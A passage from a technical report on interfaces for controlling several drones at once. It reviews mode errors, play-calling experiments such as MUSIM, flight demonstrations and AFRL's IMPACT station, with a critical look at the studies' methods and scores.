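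For example, pushing the Predator's joystick forward or back normally commands a rate of climb or descent, but when the airspeed hold setting is on, the same movement commands a speed. The aircraft changes speed partly by raising or lowering its nose, so a pilot who wants to climb and has forgotten about airspeed hold sees the nose move and may think the climb command worked.

FLEX-IT's stick has more meanings than the Predator's. Confusing them is riskier in one direction than the other:

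- An operator who thinks they are drawing a noodle, but is in manual mode, banks the real drone with the first movement of the stick.
- An operator who thinks they are flying manually, but is drawing a noodle, only bends a line on the map. This is harmless unless the drone needs to turn immediately.

The confirmation switch doesn't protect operators in the first case because manual control doesn't use it. ALOA participants had already worked more slowly when two tasks were at different levels of automation, which Ruff and Calhoun attributed to mode errors.

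Williams also cites a study of airline crews who had to change their flight plan, intercept a radio course, climb and enter a holding pattern. Crews of the more automated MD-88 reported a higher workload, took longer and talked to each other twice as much as crews of the older DC-9. The MD-88 crews had more levels of control to choose from, while the DC-9 crews flew by hand. All the crews completed the task safely. The aircraft differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that having more options can slow crews down even when they don't choose a wrong one.

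Williams recommends a "modeless" design, in which each kind of command would have its own on-screen control that always does the same thing. The pilot might drag a waypoint to change the route and use a separate slider to turn, without first selecting "route mode" or "turn mode". The design would not restrict the pilot to one level of control, because air traffic controllers may ask for a new heading or altitude faster than the pilot can rearrange waypoints.

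Parts of FLEX-IT already come close to this. A spoken micro-play, such as a new heading, means the same thing whatever the stick is set to. The noodle could work similarly if the operator dragged the line with a mouse and used the stick only to fly the drone, but pilots would lose the familiar controls they liked.

Separate controls do not remove the problem entirely. If the pilot turns a drone away from its route with the slider, something still has to determine whether it later returns. The pilot can misremember that state even though the screen has no mode switch. Williams's argument is therefore strongest in its narrower claim that a single control should not have several meanings. The review surveyed existing systems and did not test a modeless one, so it shows how mode errors can arise but not how many a modeless station would prevent.

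Draper and Bartik want designers to stop talking about "autonomous systems" and aim for "autonomy-capable" ones, which people can run at several levels of involvement, from operating them directly to letting them act alone. A fair test would have people control the same drones with the same commands, using a mode selector in one version and separate controls in the other, and count the commands that did something unintended.

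### FleetScape

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of moving between modes. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and sees small drones inspecting buildings in a miniature three-dimensional city. The drones normally choose and inspect surfaces by themselves, which is this report's fully autonomous mode. The operator can also place waypoints for one drone, or fly it manually with two handheld controllers while watching its camera feed.

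When the operator takes manual control of a drone, the interface marks it in yellow on the model and on a flat map, and shows "Manual" on a status board and the drone's control panel. The operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time. The others keep inspecting, or hold position if they have a serious problem. When a drone finishes a route that the operator drew, it automatically goes to the nearest uninspected surface. Eight of the 18 AFRL pilots wanted similar behaviour after an avoidance manoeuvre.

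An early version centred, turned and enlarged the model around whichever drone the operator selected. This helped pilots switch to close control faster, but they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the team replaced it with a gentler zoom. AFRL's camera experiment also suggested that a fast change of view is not always a good one.

Six experienced drone pilots each supervised fleets of five, ten and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes, in varying order. The simulation stopped three times in each session for questions about the mission and the drones. The totals in the last row are calculated from the averages per drone.

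| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered in total, out of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Two of the questions came close to measuring whether pilots knew if they or the automation was flying each drone. Pilots had to say how many drones were no longer on automatic inspection, and why (a lost GPS signal, a near collision, a landing or a manual takeover). With five drones, they scored 0.88 on both questions. With ten, they scored 0.59 on the number and 0.56 on the reasons, despite the yellow markers and the status board.

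Xu and colleagues put the limit at around ten drones and consider five to ten the practical range. The drop in awareness between five and ten suggests that the lower end is safer when a missed warning could cause a crash. Most of the professional pilots also thought five was realistic outside a simulator. The lower output per drone with 15 drones is weaker evidence that the operator was overloaded, because the fleet was already covering about 90% of the points and some drones may have had little left to inspect.

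Fleet size also changed which modes pilots used. With five drones, they intervened by hand more often, and one rearranged routes to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they mostly left the drones alone unless something went wrong. One pilot said of manual control in the largest fleet, "just let it go; it will be easier that way." Pilots therefore switched modes least when they had the most drones to look after, which fits the RoboFlag result that flexible interfaces helped with four robots but not with eight.

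Pilots liked the system, rating its usefulness 5.3 out of 7 and their intention to use it 6. Xu and colleagues conclude that it makes mode changes clearer, but this is based on pilots' comments. They did not compare it with an ordinary screen or with a version that lacked one of the modes. Six people are also too few for precise estimates. The study is more informative about how a larger fleet affects the operator than about whether graded control helps.

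FleetScape also has nothing like a play for several drones. The only option between full automation and hand-flying is to edit one drone's route at a time, which takes too long with 15 drones. Two of the pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so the operator could direct a whole group at once.

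## Plays tested against manual control, in the simulator and in flight

Researchers used MUSIM, a US Army simulator for controlling several drones, to measure how well people did the same kind of mission with and without plays. FleetScape had no plays to test, and pilots judged FLEX-IT mostly by trying it out.

In "manual" control on MUSIM, the operator clicks and drags waypoints on a map and points the cameras by hand, while an autopilot flies each drone between the waypoints. The experiments therefore compare plays with waypoint control rather than with flying by stick and throttle.

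### From six actions to two

One MUSIM experiment, apparently the one that Fern and Shively published in 2009, varied how much of an attack the operator had to carry out step by step. Shively and Sadler, in *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, list the steps:

| Kind of control | What the operator does | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Arm the laser, point it at the target, send the coordinates to the armed drone, switch to that drone, arm the missile, fire | 6 |
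| Scripts | Choose the laser script, switch drones, arm the weapons, fire | 4 |
| Plays | Choose "Prosecute Target", fire | 2 |

The operator gives the order to fire in all three cases. Operators reacted faster, did better on a secondary task and reported a lower workload when they used plays. Shively and Sadler present these results as charts, without significance tests or the number of participants, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

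Two actions predictably take less time than six, so the more important question is whether operators use the time they save to do the rest of the mission better. Fern and colleagues list a 2010 study of three levels of delegation, by Shaw, Emfield, Parasuraman and colleagues, among the studies in which plays improved both performance and workload. Their own experiment, published in 2018, had more mixed results.

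### Two operators sharing the drones

The team, from NASA, AFRL and several Israeli institutions, recruited six pairs of young men who were already friends or co-workers. All 12 played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had experience as a pilot, drone operator or soldier. Each pair shared either three or five simulated drones.

One person watched the entrance of a building downtown, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road. In each eight-minute mission, 30 civilian vehicles and six to eight military ones appeared across the two areas. Participants had to mark the civilian vehicles as friendly and keep a camera on each military vehicle until it stopped. Two to four of the military vehicles suddenly acquired a gun, which made them high-value targets that participants were supposed to destroy. Before firing, participants had to find and track the target with a second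 drone. They also had to answer chat questions about the mission, such as how many targets they had tracked.

Both people could see the video from every drone, but only one could control a given drone at a time. To take over a drone their partner controlled, they had to request it and wait for the partner to agree.

Each pair worked with three versions of the controls:

- **Manual:** Participants set waypoints and pointed cameras separately for each drone.
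- **Sensor tools:** Participants also had three aids. One showed where every camera was looking and previewed which drones would have a good view of a place. Another adjusted the zoom to keep the same area of ground in the picture. The last coupled drones together so that their cameras pointed at the same spot.
- **Plays:** "Surveillance" sent drones to circle and watch chosen points. "Route Recon" flew them around a road while their cameras swept along it. "Prosecute Target" locked the drones' cameras on a target and put a laser and a missile on standby, but the operator still had to switch on the laser and fire.

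With plays, participants could choose the drones themselves or let the software choose from those they controlled. Everyone had about 90 minutes of general briefing and practice, then two practice missions with each version before the four test missions. The order of the versions varied between pairs.

### What plays improved

| Measure | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets correctly struck | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
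| Time for a strike downtown | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Composite score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Compared with manual control, plays halved the time a strike took downtown and helped people mark more civilian vehicles. Strike accuracy differed slightly between the two, but not significantly. The version of the controls also had no significant effect on the share of military vehicles people tracked, which averaged 59%, or on how long strikes took on the suburban road.

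Manual strikes downtown were probably slow because the operator had to find the same truck again with the second drone, among tall buildings and other traffic. "Prosecute Target" pointed the second drone's camera automatically. Coupling the drones did much the same, and people with the sensor tools struck just as quickly. Much of the time saved therefore seems to come from passing a target's location from one drone to another, which a control station could do without plays.

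However, people with the sensor tools struck only about half as many targets as people with plays. Fern and colleagues suggest this was because it was less obvious when to use a sensor tool, while each play matched one of the tasks. This is plausible, since the participants had only just learned the controls and had to work out when to couple two cameras. They might have done better with more practice.

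Fern and colleagues report that participants rated the sensor tools and the plays equally useful for the mission, at 6.75 out of 7 on average. But many participants felt the tools made their strikes worse.

### What plays did not improve

Workload ratings were about halfway up the scale for all three versions and did not differ significantly. Fern and colleagues think plays may still have freed some capacity, because people marked more civilian vehicles when they used plays. If people put in roughly the same effort whatever the controls, an easier interface would let them get more done without lowering their workload ratings.

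The chat results fit this explanation less well. People answered messages faster with plays than with manual control, which suggests spare capacity, but they also answered fewer of them, by less than one message per mission. Fern and colleagues suspect that people using plays or sensor tools focused too narrowly on the video, while manual control made them look around the whole screen. The faster replies could also be misleading, because an average reply time leaves out unanswered messages, so people who skip messages when they are busy can appear to respond faster.

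An operator at the air-base gate could miss a question about how many drones are in use without much harm, but the same chat window might carry a warning that a target is friendly. The experiment did not include warnings like that, so it can't show whether people would have noticed them.

### How one wrong strike changes the score

Plays had a composite score of 66.2% and manual control 61.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, though the paper's abstract ranks plays first. Both were significantly better than the sensor tools. The researchers used Fisher's least significant difference, a lenient test that does not adjust for multiple comparisons.

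The real uncertainty is probably greater than the analysis implies, because the analysis allowed for differences between individual participants but not between pairs. Two people sharing drones affect each other's results, since a drone that is helping one of them is unavailable to the other. In some respects the experiment therefore had six independent teams rather than 12 independent people.

The composite score also depends heavily on a few rare events. The table below shows the maximum for a mission with three high-value targets, seven vehicles to track, 30 civilian vehicles and six messages.

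| Event | Number | Points for each success | Penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a high-value target | 3 | 50 | 100 for striking anything else | 150 |
| Track a military vehicle | 7 | 20 | 10 for each one missed | 140 |
| Mark a civilian vehicle | 30 | 5 | 2 for each one missed | 150 |
| Answer a message | 6 | 10 | 5 for each one missed | 60 |
| **Total** | | | | **500** |

An operator loses 100 points for one wrong strike, as many as they earn by marking 20 civilian vehicles or striking two targets correctly. An operator who does everything else right but fires on a delivery van scores 400 out of 500, or 80%. Another operator makes no wrong strikes but misses ten civilian vehicles and two messages. This operator loses seven points for each missed vehicle (the five not earned plus a penalty of two) and 15 for each missed message. The total loss is 70 + 30 = 100 points, so the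 score is also 80%.

In a 500-point mission, the 4.6-percentage-point gap between plays and manual control is 23 points, less than a quarter of the penalty for one wrong strike. If plays and manual control were otherwise equal, one extra wrong strike in every four or five manual missions would produce that gap. Fern and colleagues do not report the number of wrong strikes, so we can't tell from the score whether people using plays made fewer serious mistakes or just did slightly better on routine work.

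The heavy penalty is still reasonable. A wrong strike loses twice as many points as a correct one gains, which discourages risky shots better than the MIT experiment's scoring did. The weakness is that the score combines rare disasters and routine successes into one number, which is especially a problem with only a few missions per person.

The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. With plays, people struck 60.4% of the targets and marked 66.2% of the civilian vehicles. Even if they answered every message correctly and made no wrong strikes, the rule gives about 57% for the example mission, using the overall average of 59% for tracking, rather than the published 66.2%. The results for individual tasks are therefore firmer evidence than the composite score. They favour plays for marking vehicles and for fast strikes downtown, although the composite score ignores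 speed.

The three plays also closely matched the participants' main tasks, which were watching a building, watching a road and striking a target. Fern and colleagues conclude that the experiment confirmed the value of plays designed for specific tasks, but warn that a small set of plays may help less where tasks change often. The experiment did not test this, because it had no task that the plays fitted badly. The participants' gaming experience may instead have favoured manual control, by making them unusually good at steering cameras by hand.

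### Adding more drones

Pairs scored higher with five drones (a composite average of 61.7%) than with three (55.2%). The extra drones made no significant difference to tracking or striking targets, but they helped people mark civilian vehicles. The share marked rose from 47% to 60% downtown and from 62% to 70% on the road. Fern and colleagues infer that people prioritized the most important tasks when drones were scarce.

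They also suggest that pairs could have handled more than five drones, because workload remained moderate. That is possible, but five drones between two people is only 2.5 each, fewer than the four robots each person had when flexible control helped in RoboFlag. The scores left plenty of room for improvement, and moderate workload ratings don't show that operators would notice problems with a larger fleet.

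NASA later worked with Uber on having a small group of operators share a larger number of aircraft. Plays shorten the interaction time, which is one of the two times in the fan-out formula. Shively and Sadler add a third factor, which is how the demands are spread out over time.

The strike times from the MUSIM experiment show how much this could matter. Suppose each drone can manage alone for 120 seconds and then needs a strike like those downtown. The simple fan-out formula gives 120/64.5 + 1 = 2.9 drones with manual control and 120/33.1 + 1 = 4.6 with plays. But real missions have few strikes, and plays did not significantly shorten strikes on the road. The improvement therefore applies only where the manual work is slow and the play removes most of it.

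In the work with Uber, ten people qualified to fly small drones talked through four scenarios, from a routine flight to different problems affecting several aircraft at once. On average, they thought one person could normally manage 12.8 aircraft, with answers ranging from five to 20. They generally preferred a high level of automation with the option to take control of an aircraft, although two wanted full automation throughout. These are opinions from a walkthrough rather than measurements of people doing the job. Because the answers varied so widely, pilots' estimates of what they could handle are a poor basis for setting staffing levels.

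### Calling plays by voice in flight

On 23 April 2009, researchers tried delegation control in a flight demonstration at Fort Ord, California, using an urban scenario. The station controlled an RMAX (a small uncrewed helicopter made by Yamaha), a ground rover from Carnegie Mellon University, and two simulated drones, a Shadow and a Sky Warrior. The helicopter and the rover had to coordinate the delivery of a load slung beneath the helicopter.

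Operators could call plays by voice, using speech recognition from the Air Force. Their average reaction time to mission events was significantly shorter with speech, because a spoken command let them skip several menu steps. This was especially useful when time was short.

The result is about how operators call a play, not whether plays are better than manual control. If finding a play takes six menu selections, much of the time it saves may be lost before the drones start moving. Saying the play's name avoids this, if the operator remembers it and the software recognises it. Speech might have helped less at a station with a shorter menu.

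Shively and Sadler also list reduced workload and high situation awareness among the demonstration's features, but give no measurements for either. The flight showed that one station could direct two real and two simulated vehicles together, but not how well an operator would cope with four real ones that could lose their links or run low on fuel.

A second flight demonstration took place at Fort Hunter Liggett, also in California, on 19 May 2011. It used a Boeing ScanEagle, an RMAX and two simulated drones. This time the aims included collecting data on operators' performance and workload, and using one vehicle's sensor to direct another's, either towards a target or to support a convoy. The team concentrated on three plays: scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire.

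In Shively and Sadler's example, a single command calls the play for troops under fire. A Predator watches over the troops and looks for a way out, a Shadow gives the operator a wider view, and a Fire Scout helicopter drops medical supplies. Without the play, the operator would have to choose and direct all three aircraft while talking to the troops under fire.

### Fifteen demonstrations in eight countries

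The delegation-control work was also part of a NATO research group on supervisory control, HFM-170. NATO's human factors panel had told the group to hold joint demonstrations instead of just discussing research papers. The group met about every six months for three years, usually around one or more demonstrations in the host country. *Introduction* (Draper and van Breda, 2012) lists 15 demonstrations in eight countries. Many used real vehicles in the air, on the ground or on the water.

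These live tests covered conditions that MUSIM left out. In the simulator, every drone kept a fixed speed and height, and control passed between people as soon as the owner agreed. A real handover depends on a working data link, and wind changes a real drone's speed over the ground. A play that relies on an instant handover may fail with real equipment, even if its plan is correct.

The demonstrations also covered problems that plays alone don't solve:

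- Canadian researchers worked on collision avoidance and formation control for several vehicles.
- A Dutch team compared two ways of finding a sound through a remote vehicle: three-dimensional audio that followed the operator's head movements, and a directional microphone steered by joystick.
- Swedish researchers studied how operators switch between several ground robots.
- A Portuguese project looked at how to divide the work among operators who control several drones.

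Cooperation was harder to arrange. Members had no additional money, their schedules conflicted, and international restrictions limited what they could share. Before the demonstrations began, each team said how much help it wanted to plan, run and analyse its own, and the other countries said what they could offer. Only the Netherlands and the United States combined their resources in a single demonstration.

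The demonstrations used different vehicles, tasks and interfaces, so nobody can combine their results to estimate how much plays improve on manual control. That estimate would require the same operators to fly the same live mission several times with plays and several times under manual control.

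## IMPACT, one operator and twelve vehicles

AFRL's IMPACT control station gives one person 25 plays and 12 vehicles for defending a simulated military base, whereas the pairs in the MUSIM experiment had three plays and at most five drones. Four of IMPACT's vehicles fly, four drive and four travel on water. An early version had 13 plays and six vehicles. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that combines an interface for calling plays with software for allocating vehicles, planning routes and recommending courses of action. A Pentagon autonomy research programme funded the work, which ran from fiscal year 2014 to 2016.

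The vehicles patrol the base until the operator gives them another task. When a commander reports an event by chat, the operator takes one or more vehicles off patrol to investigate it or guard against it. Other tasks are scheduled, such as checking the ammunition store every 30 minutes.

A second person, the sensor operator, interprets the video from the vehicles and reports what it shows. The ratio of one person to 12 vehicles therefore counts only the person who decides where the vehicles go, and a real base would need at least one more to watch the video.

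### What the designers learned from experts

A cognitive task analysis studies how experienced people do a job, including what they notice, what they decide and what information they use. The IMPACT team carried out several, with base-defence experts and with operators of uncrewed vehicles. A security officer knows what to do about a strange boat near the base, and a drone operator knows what can go wrong when a drone flies out to look at it. The analyses shaped both the simulated mission and the interface.

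The designers wanted the interface to support three kinds of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, such as recognising a symbol and clicking on it. Rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, such as a checklist for unidentified boats. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning through a situation that has no procedure, such as deciding which of two urgent tasks can wait. The designers used ecological interface design, which tries to make the limits and relationships in the work visible so that people don't have to infer them. For example, a map that shows a drone's route bending around a no-fly zone also shows why the drone will take longer to arrive.

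Interviews with experts are a good source of checklists for events the experts have encountered or thought about. They are less useful for events nobody expects, where the operator has to rely on knowledge-based behaviour. IMPACT therefore also needs ways to compare plans and build new ones.

### Several programs behind one screen

IMPACT consists of separate programs. An AFRL software framework called Fusion links them and draws what the operator sees.

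| Part | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Task manager | Chat messages and the base's checklists | A list of tasks, with links to suitable plays |
| Agent (CECEP) | The play, the place and any constraints | A recommended vehicle or group of vehicles |
| Planner (UxAS) | The task and the chosen vehicles | Routes that avoid no-fly zones |
| Simulator (AMASE) | The accepted plan | The vehicles' movements and condition |
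| Monitor | The progress of the accepted plan | The play's status, and warnings |

Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, give the example of a call to watch a building from the air. The agent recommends a drone based on travel time, fuel use and similar factors. The planner works out the best route, and the monitor tracks the play's progress.

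The choice of vehicle and the choice of route depend on each other. Suppose drone 1 is 6 km from the building and drone 2 is 8 km away, but a no-fly zone forces drone 1 to take a 10 km route. At 30 metres per second, drone 1 would arrive about a minute after drone 2. An agent that compared only straight-line distances would wrongly recommend drone 1. The operator has a chance to catch such a mistake because Fusion shows the route before the drone sets off.

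The programs communicate through a hub, where each posts its messages and can subscribe to those it needs from the others. Developers can therefore add a new planner or speech recogniser without rebuilding the whole station. However, the programs use several message formats. *Fusion Framework* (Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues, 2018) reports that one program sometimes sent another a message in an unexpected form, which caused problems. Teams could also cause problems by changing a message definition without telling the others.

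The operator sees none of this traffic. In an earlier paper, *Fusion*, Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper (2015) write that the operator defines a goal and approves a plan, and all the work in between seems to happen inside Fusion. They call this "transparent", in the programmer's sense that the user does not notice the separate parts. Hiding the parts keeps the screen simple but could make a poor plan harder to diagnose. If a drone is going to arrive late, the agent may have picked the wrong drone or the planner may have picked a slow route, and each problem needs a different correction from the operator.

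The station has four screens. The upper centre screen shows a live map with every vehicle and its route. The left screen holds reference information, and the right screen shows video. The lower centre screen is the "sandbox", where the operator calls and edits plays on a second map. The live map stays in view while the operator edits a plan, and the changes do not reach the vehicles until the operator commits to them.

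### An unidentified boat

Suppose that at 10:00 the commander reports an unidentified boat heading for the base. With the later version of IMPACT, the response could go like this:

1. **Message.** The report appears in the chat window. No vehicle has moved. The operator can ask the station aloud which vehicle could reach the boat fastest, and gets a spoken and written answer.

2. **Task.** The task manager shows the message with the steps from the relevant checklist below it. The operator can open a step to read more, or click a button for the play that the step requires. The operator can also ignore the checklist and call a different play.

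3. **Play call.** The button opens a workbook for the play, which is to watch a point from the air. The operator clicks on the boat's position. They could also have started from the map, from a panel of play icons or by speaking.

4. **Proposed plan.** Fusion sends the play and the place to the agent, which recommends drone 1. The planner computes a route and returns it to Fusion. The operator sees the route as a dashed line, with arrival at 10:04. On the live map, drone 1 is still on patrol.

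5. **Edits.** Haze has come in from the sea, and the software has no information about it. The operator changes the visibility setting, and the agent recommends drone 3, which has an infrared camera but will not arrive until 10:06. The operator could also have chosen drone 3 directly, or changed the camera, the priority or the pattern the drone will fly around the boat.

6. **Confirmation.** At 10:01 the operator clicks a check mark or says "Confirm", and the plan goes to the vehicle. Before this the operator can still drop it at no cost. But an operator who turns to another task and forgets to confirm leaves the boat unwatched.

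7. **Execution.** The dashed line becomes solid, and drone 3 leaves its patrol. The operator can follow its progress in a list of active plays. They can still edit the play, for instance by changing the circle around the boat to a figure of eight, or take over the drone's movement by hand.

8. **Warning.** At 10:02 drone 3 meets a headwind that cuts its speed over the ground from 30 to 20 metres per second. It has covered 1.8 km of its 9 km route, so the remaining 7.2 km will take six minutes instead of four. The monitor warns that the drone will arrive at 10:08 instead of 10:06. The operator can accept the delay or send drone 1 as well, which could arrive at 10:05 but might see little through the haze.

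The warning is useful because it comes four minutes before the drone is due. But like any alert based on a plan, it does not help if the operator clicked on the wrong boat.

The task manager has a similar weakness at the start of the sequence, where software extracts tasks from chat and will sometimes get them wrong. The operator can correct a wrong task by comparing it with the original message, but a message that produces no task is easier to miss, especially once the operator is used to working from the list.

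### The same job at three settings

The operator can send a drone to the boat by steering the drone, by calling a play and setting several details, or by calling a play and giving only the location.

| | Keyboard and mouse steering | Play with details set by hand | Play and place only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator gives | The drone and each waypoint or change of movement | The play, the boat's position, the visibility, the drone and the flight pattern | "Watch a point from the air" and the boat's position |
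| Software supplies | The flying | The route and any remaining details | The drone, the route and every other detail |
| The drone sets off | As soon as the operator gives the instruction | When the operator confirms the plan | When the operator confirms the plan |
| The operator learns of a delay | By watching the drone | From the monitor | From the monitor |

In IMPACT's "manual" mode, software still handles the controls, so the mode is closer to the waypoint control in MUSIM than to the stick-and-throttle flying in FLEX-IT. A button on each vehicle's dashboard turns the vehicle's automation off and on. When it is off, the operator has three commands. "Go To Waypoint" sends the vehicle to a point the operator selects, "Flight Directed" keeps it on its current heading, and "Loiter Now" makes it circle where it is.

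"Flight Directed" is the riskiest of these commands for a busy operator because it has no end point. At 30 metres per second, a drone the operator forgets for five minutes will be 9 km away. "Loiter Now" is much safer when the operator is unsure what to do. It takes very little effort and gives the operator time to look again. The Patriot crew tracking the Tornado had no easy way to get that time.

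As in Playbook, operators can build a play from basic parts when none of the 25 plays fits. Unlike steering, this doesn't require them to stay with one vehicle for the whole task.

If the operator gave only the play and the place, drone 1 would reach the boat two minutes earlier, but its camera may be useless in the haze. The operator sees the proposed plan before confirming it, so starting with the shortest call and correcting it will often take the least work.

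### A shared list of tasks

A single event can require several plays, and other events may arrive before the operator has finished. The task manager is meant to spare the operator from remembering what remains to be done. Frost and colleagues describe a version for missions in which the operator works with a teammate who has their own vehicles.

In the original design, each task appeared as an icon in a circle. The icons were in rows, with the most important tasks at the top. The circle's outline was solid if the task belonged to the operator, dotted if it belonged to the teammate, and made of dots and dashes if they shared it. Clicking an icon opened a window with the original chat message, the time since the task began and a list of subtasks. The operator could see which subtasks were complete and trade subtasks with the teammate.

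Users wanted to see more without opening each task, so Frost and colleagues redesigned the display. A bar under each icon now has one section per subtask, and a section fills in when somebody completes that subtask. Columns now replace the circles for showing who owns each task. This change should also avoid confusion with the map, where a broken line means a plan is only a proposal. The operator's own tasks and shared tasks are always visible, and a button reveals the teammate's tasks.

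The redesign also changes the colours on the map. Originally each play had its own colour, but in the new design each task has a colour that all its plays share. If a drone watches the boat while a surface vehicle goes out to meet it, the operator can see at once that both are dealing with the same event. However, the operator has to use the icons to tell the two plays apart. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the redesign when they published it.

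### What "fully autonomous" meant

*Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) describes IMPACT's range of control as running "from manual to fully autonomous". At the automated end, the operator gives a play and a place, and the software determines everything else. This report calls that playcalling rather than full autonomy, because the operator still decides whether there is a job to do and where.

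The software could not start such a play by itself either, in the sequence that Rowe and colleagues describe. Under this arrangement, called management by consent, Fusion presents the plan as a candidate, and the vehicles receive it only after the operator accepts it. The patrols come closer to this report's fully autonomous mode, because the vehicles keep moving around the base without further orders. But a vehicle leaves its patrol to chase a boat only after the operator calls a play.

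Early plans for the task manager went further, giving a software agent its own queue of tasks beside the operator's and letting each take tasks from the other. "Working agreements" would set out in advance which tasks the agent could take on and under what conditions. For example, an agreement might let the agent handle any boat more than 5 km from the base but leave closer ones to the operator. The agent could then respond to a distant boat without an order, which this report calls fully autonomous mode.

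A working agreement lets the operator decide what to delegate during a quiet period instead of during an emergency, but it is also another setting to remember. An operator who forgets the 5 km rule might wait for the agent to deal with a boat at 4 km while the task sits in the operator's own queue. Showing the two queues side by side would help, because the operator could see who had the task without recalling the rule.

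Software also took on a larger role when Frost and colleagues' participants worked in pairs. Twelve participants had an autonomous teammate instead of a human one, and it directed its own set of vehicles. In those sessions, some vehicles carried out tasks that the participant had not ordered. This differs from letting one operator's 12 vehicles act alone, since the participant and the teammate each had their own vehicles.

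### Making plans easy to change

Rowe and colleagues say in their 2018 report that operators often reject automated systems for three reasons: they cannot follow the system's reasoning, they cannot redirect it effectively when it reaches the limits of its competence, and they are unsure how it will behave when the stakes are high. These correspond to the observability, directability and predictability that Johnson and colleagues ask for in coactive design. Much of IMPACT's interface is meant to provide all three without making the operator read long explanations.

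The icons both inform the operator and act as controls. A play's icon is a circle with a symbol inside it: a plus sign for watching a point, a line for a road or a square for an area. The shape and position of marks on the circle show what kind of vehicle is involved. Other icons show the size of the target, the weather and the play's priority. To change one of these settings, the operator clicks on its icon or says the matching command. An operator who notices that the visibility setting is wrong therefore doesn't have to search a menu to fix it.

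A symbol that is also a button is easy to press by accident. This does little harm in the workbook, because the operator still has to confirm the plan. The dashboard commands for manual control have less protection, because a vehicle acts on them at once. However, the operator must first switch off the vehicle's automation, which makes a stray click less likely to send the vehicle somewhere.

Solid lines on the map mark patrols and running plays, and dashed lines mark plans that the operator is still developing. The sandbox map can show both, so without this distinction the operator could easily see a finished-looking route to the boat and think a drone was on its way. Patrol routes are white, routes under manual control are dark grey, and each play has its own colour. The dashboard of a vehicle in a play has a border in that play's colour, so the operator can match the vehicle to its route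 without reading labels. With a dozen vehicles, though, there may be too many colours to tell apart quickly.

Menus leave out plays that would not work. Right-clicking on a surface vehicle opens a ring of icons showing only the plays it can perform, and clicking on a place brings up the plays that suit that place. An operator who starts from a place lets the agent choose the vehicle, while one who starts from a vehicle has already made that choice. Short menus are faster to use, but they don't explain why a play is missing. An operator who expects to find "watch a road" and doesn't see it may wonder whether the vehicle lacks the right equipment or the software has made a mistake.

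IMPACT can also present several courses of action and show why it generated them. In the boat example, it might offer drone 1 for its speed, drone 3 for its infrared camera, and a surface vehicle that would get a closer look but arrive ten minutes later. If the display shows that drone 1 ranks first because of its arrival time, the operator can see that the ranking doesn't account for the haze. Without that reason, the operator has to either trust the ranking or compare the options alone.

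Extra plans take time to read, so an operator facing three alarms may be better off with one plan. Three plans that send the same drone by slightly different routes would also give the operator little choice. The AFRL team studied how many plans to show and how much they should differ. Calhoun and colleagues cite that work alongside studies of displays for comparing plans.

Fusion also lets an operator examine the software's decisions by pausing and rewinding the mission, since it records the state of its components about 30 times a second. The idea for the sandbox came from this feature, because the operator needed somewhere to look at the past while the other screens stayed live. Rowe and colleagues also want analysts to be able to stop a replay partway through, change something and let the simulation continue from there. After seeing in a replay that the agent sent drone 1 to the boat,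 an analyst could rerun that moment with poor visibility to see whether haze would have changed its choice. This would mostly help people who study the system afterwards, since an operator with a boat approaching has little time to experiment.

Calhoun and colleagues list directability among the subjects that need more research, especially for complex missions in which people and software work together. IMPACT gives the operator many ways to change a plan, but the software has fewer ways to find out what the operator is trying to achieve. When the operator replaces drone 1 with drone 3, for example, the reason might be the haze, drone 1's low fuel or a plan to use drone 1 elsewhere. An agent that asked for the reason could apply the answer to its next recommendation, but the question would take up some of the operator's time.

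## What the IMPACT evaluations found

AFRL tested IMPACT in two experiments with people who had defended bases or operated drones. The first used an early version with six vehicles, and the second compared the 12-vehicle station with one without plays. Elizabeth Frost of AFRL later used IMPACT to study how an operator and a teammate should divide the work. In 2018, an allied version controlled real vehicles at an Australian naval base.

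### A first trial with six vehicles

Seven volunteers from a US Air Force base took part in the first experiment. Three had flown drones such as the Predator and Global Hawk, and four were security personnel who had defended bases in countries including Iraq and Afghanistan. One ran out of time, which left six.

After about an hour of training, each participant worked through one 20-minute scenario with three drones, two ground vehicles and one surface vehicle. They had 13 plays to choose from. At the start, a drone was investigating a suspicious boat while the other vehicles patrolled. Chat messages then reported further events, and each participant called about five plays in response.

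The team ran the trial to find out what to improve before expanding the station. The trial had no second station for comparison, so it could not show whether IMPACT was better than what operators already had. It did expose serious problems with touch and speech, two of the three ways of giving commands.

### IMPACT against a station without plays

The second experiment had eight participants, four on active duty and four who had served earlier. Six had piloted drones, one had operated the sensors on Predators and Reapers, and one was an expert in base defence. Their average age was 44. They trained for a full day and completed four one-hour missions on another day, two with IMPACT and two with a baseline station. With each station, one mission was more complex than the other. The team varied which station participants used first.

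The missions combined emergencies with routine work. A participant might have to photograph all four sides of a building at set intervals, keep a drone scouting ahead of a ground vehicle, and tell the commander how long a show of force would take to reach a gate.

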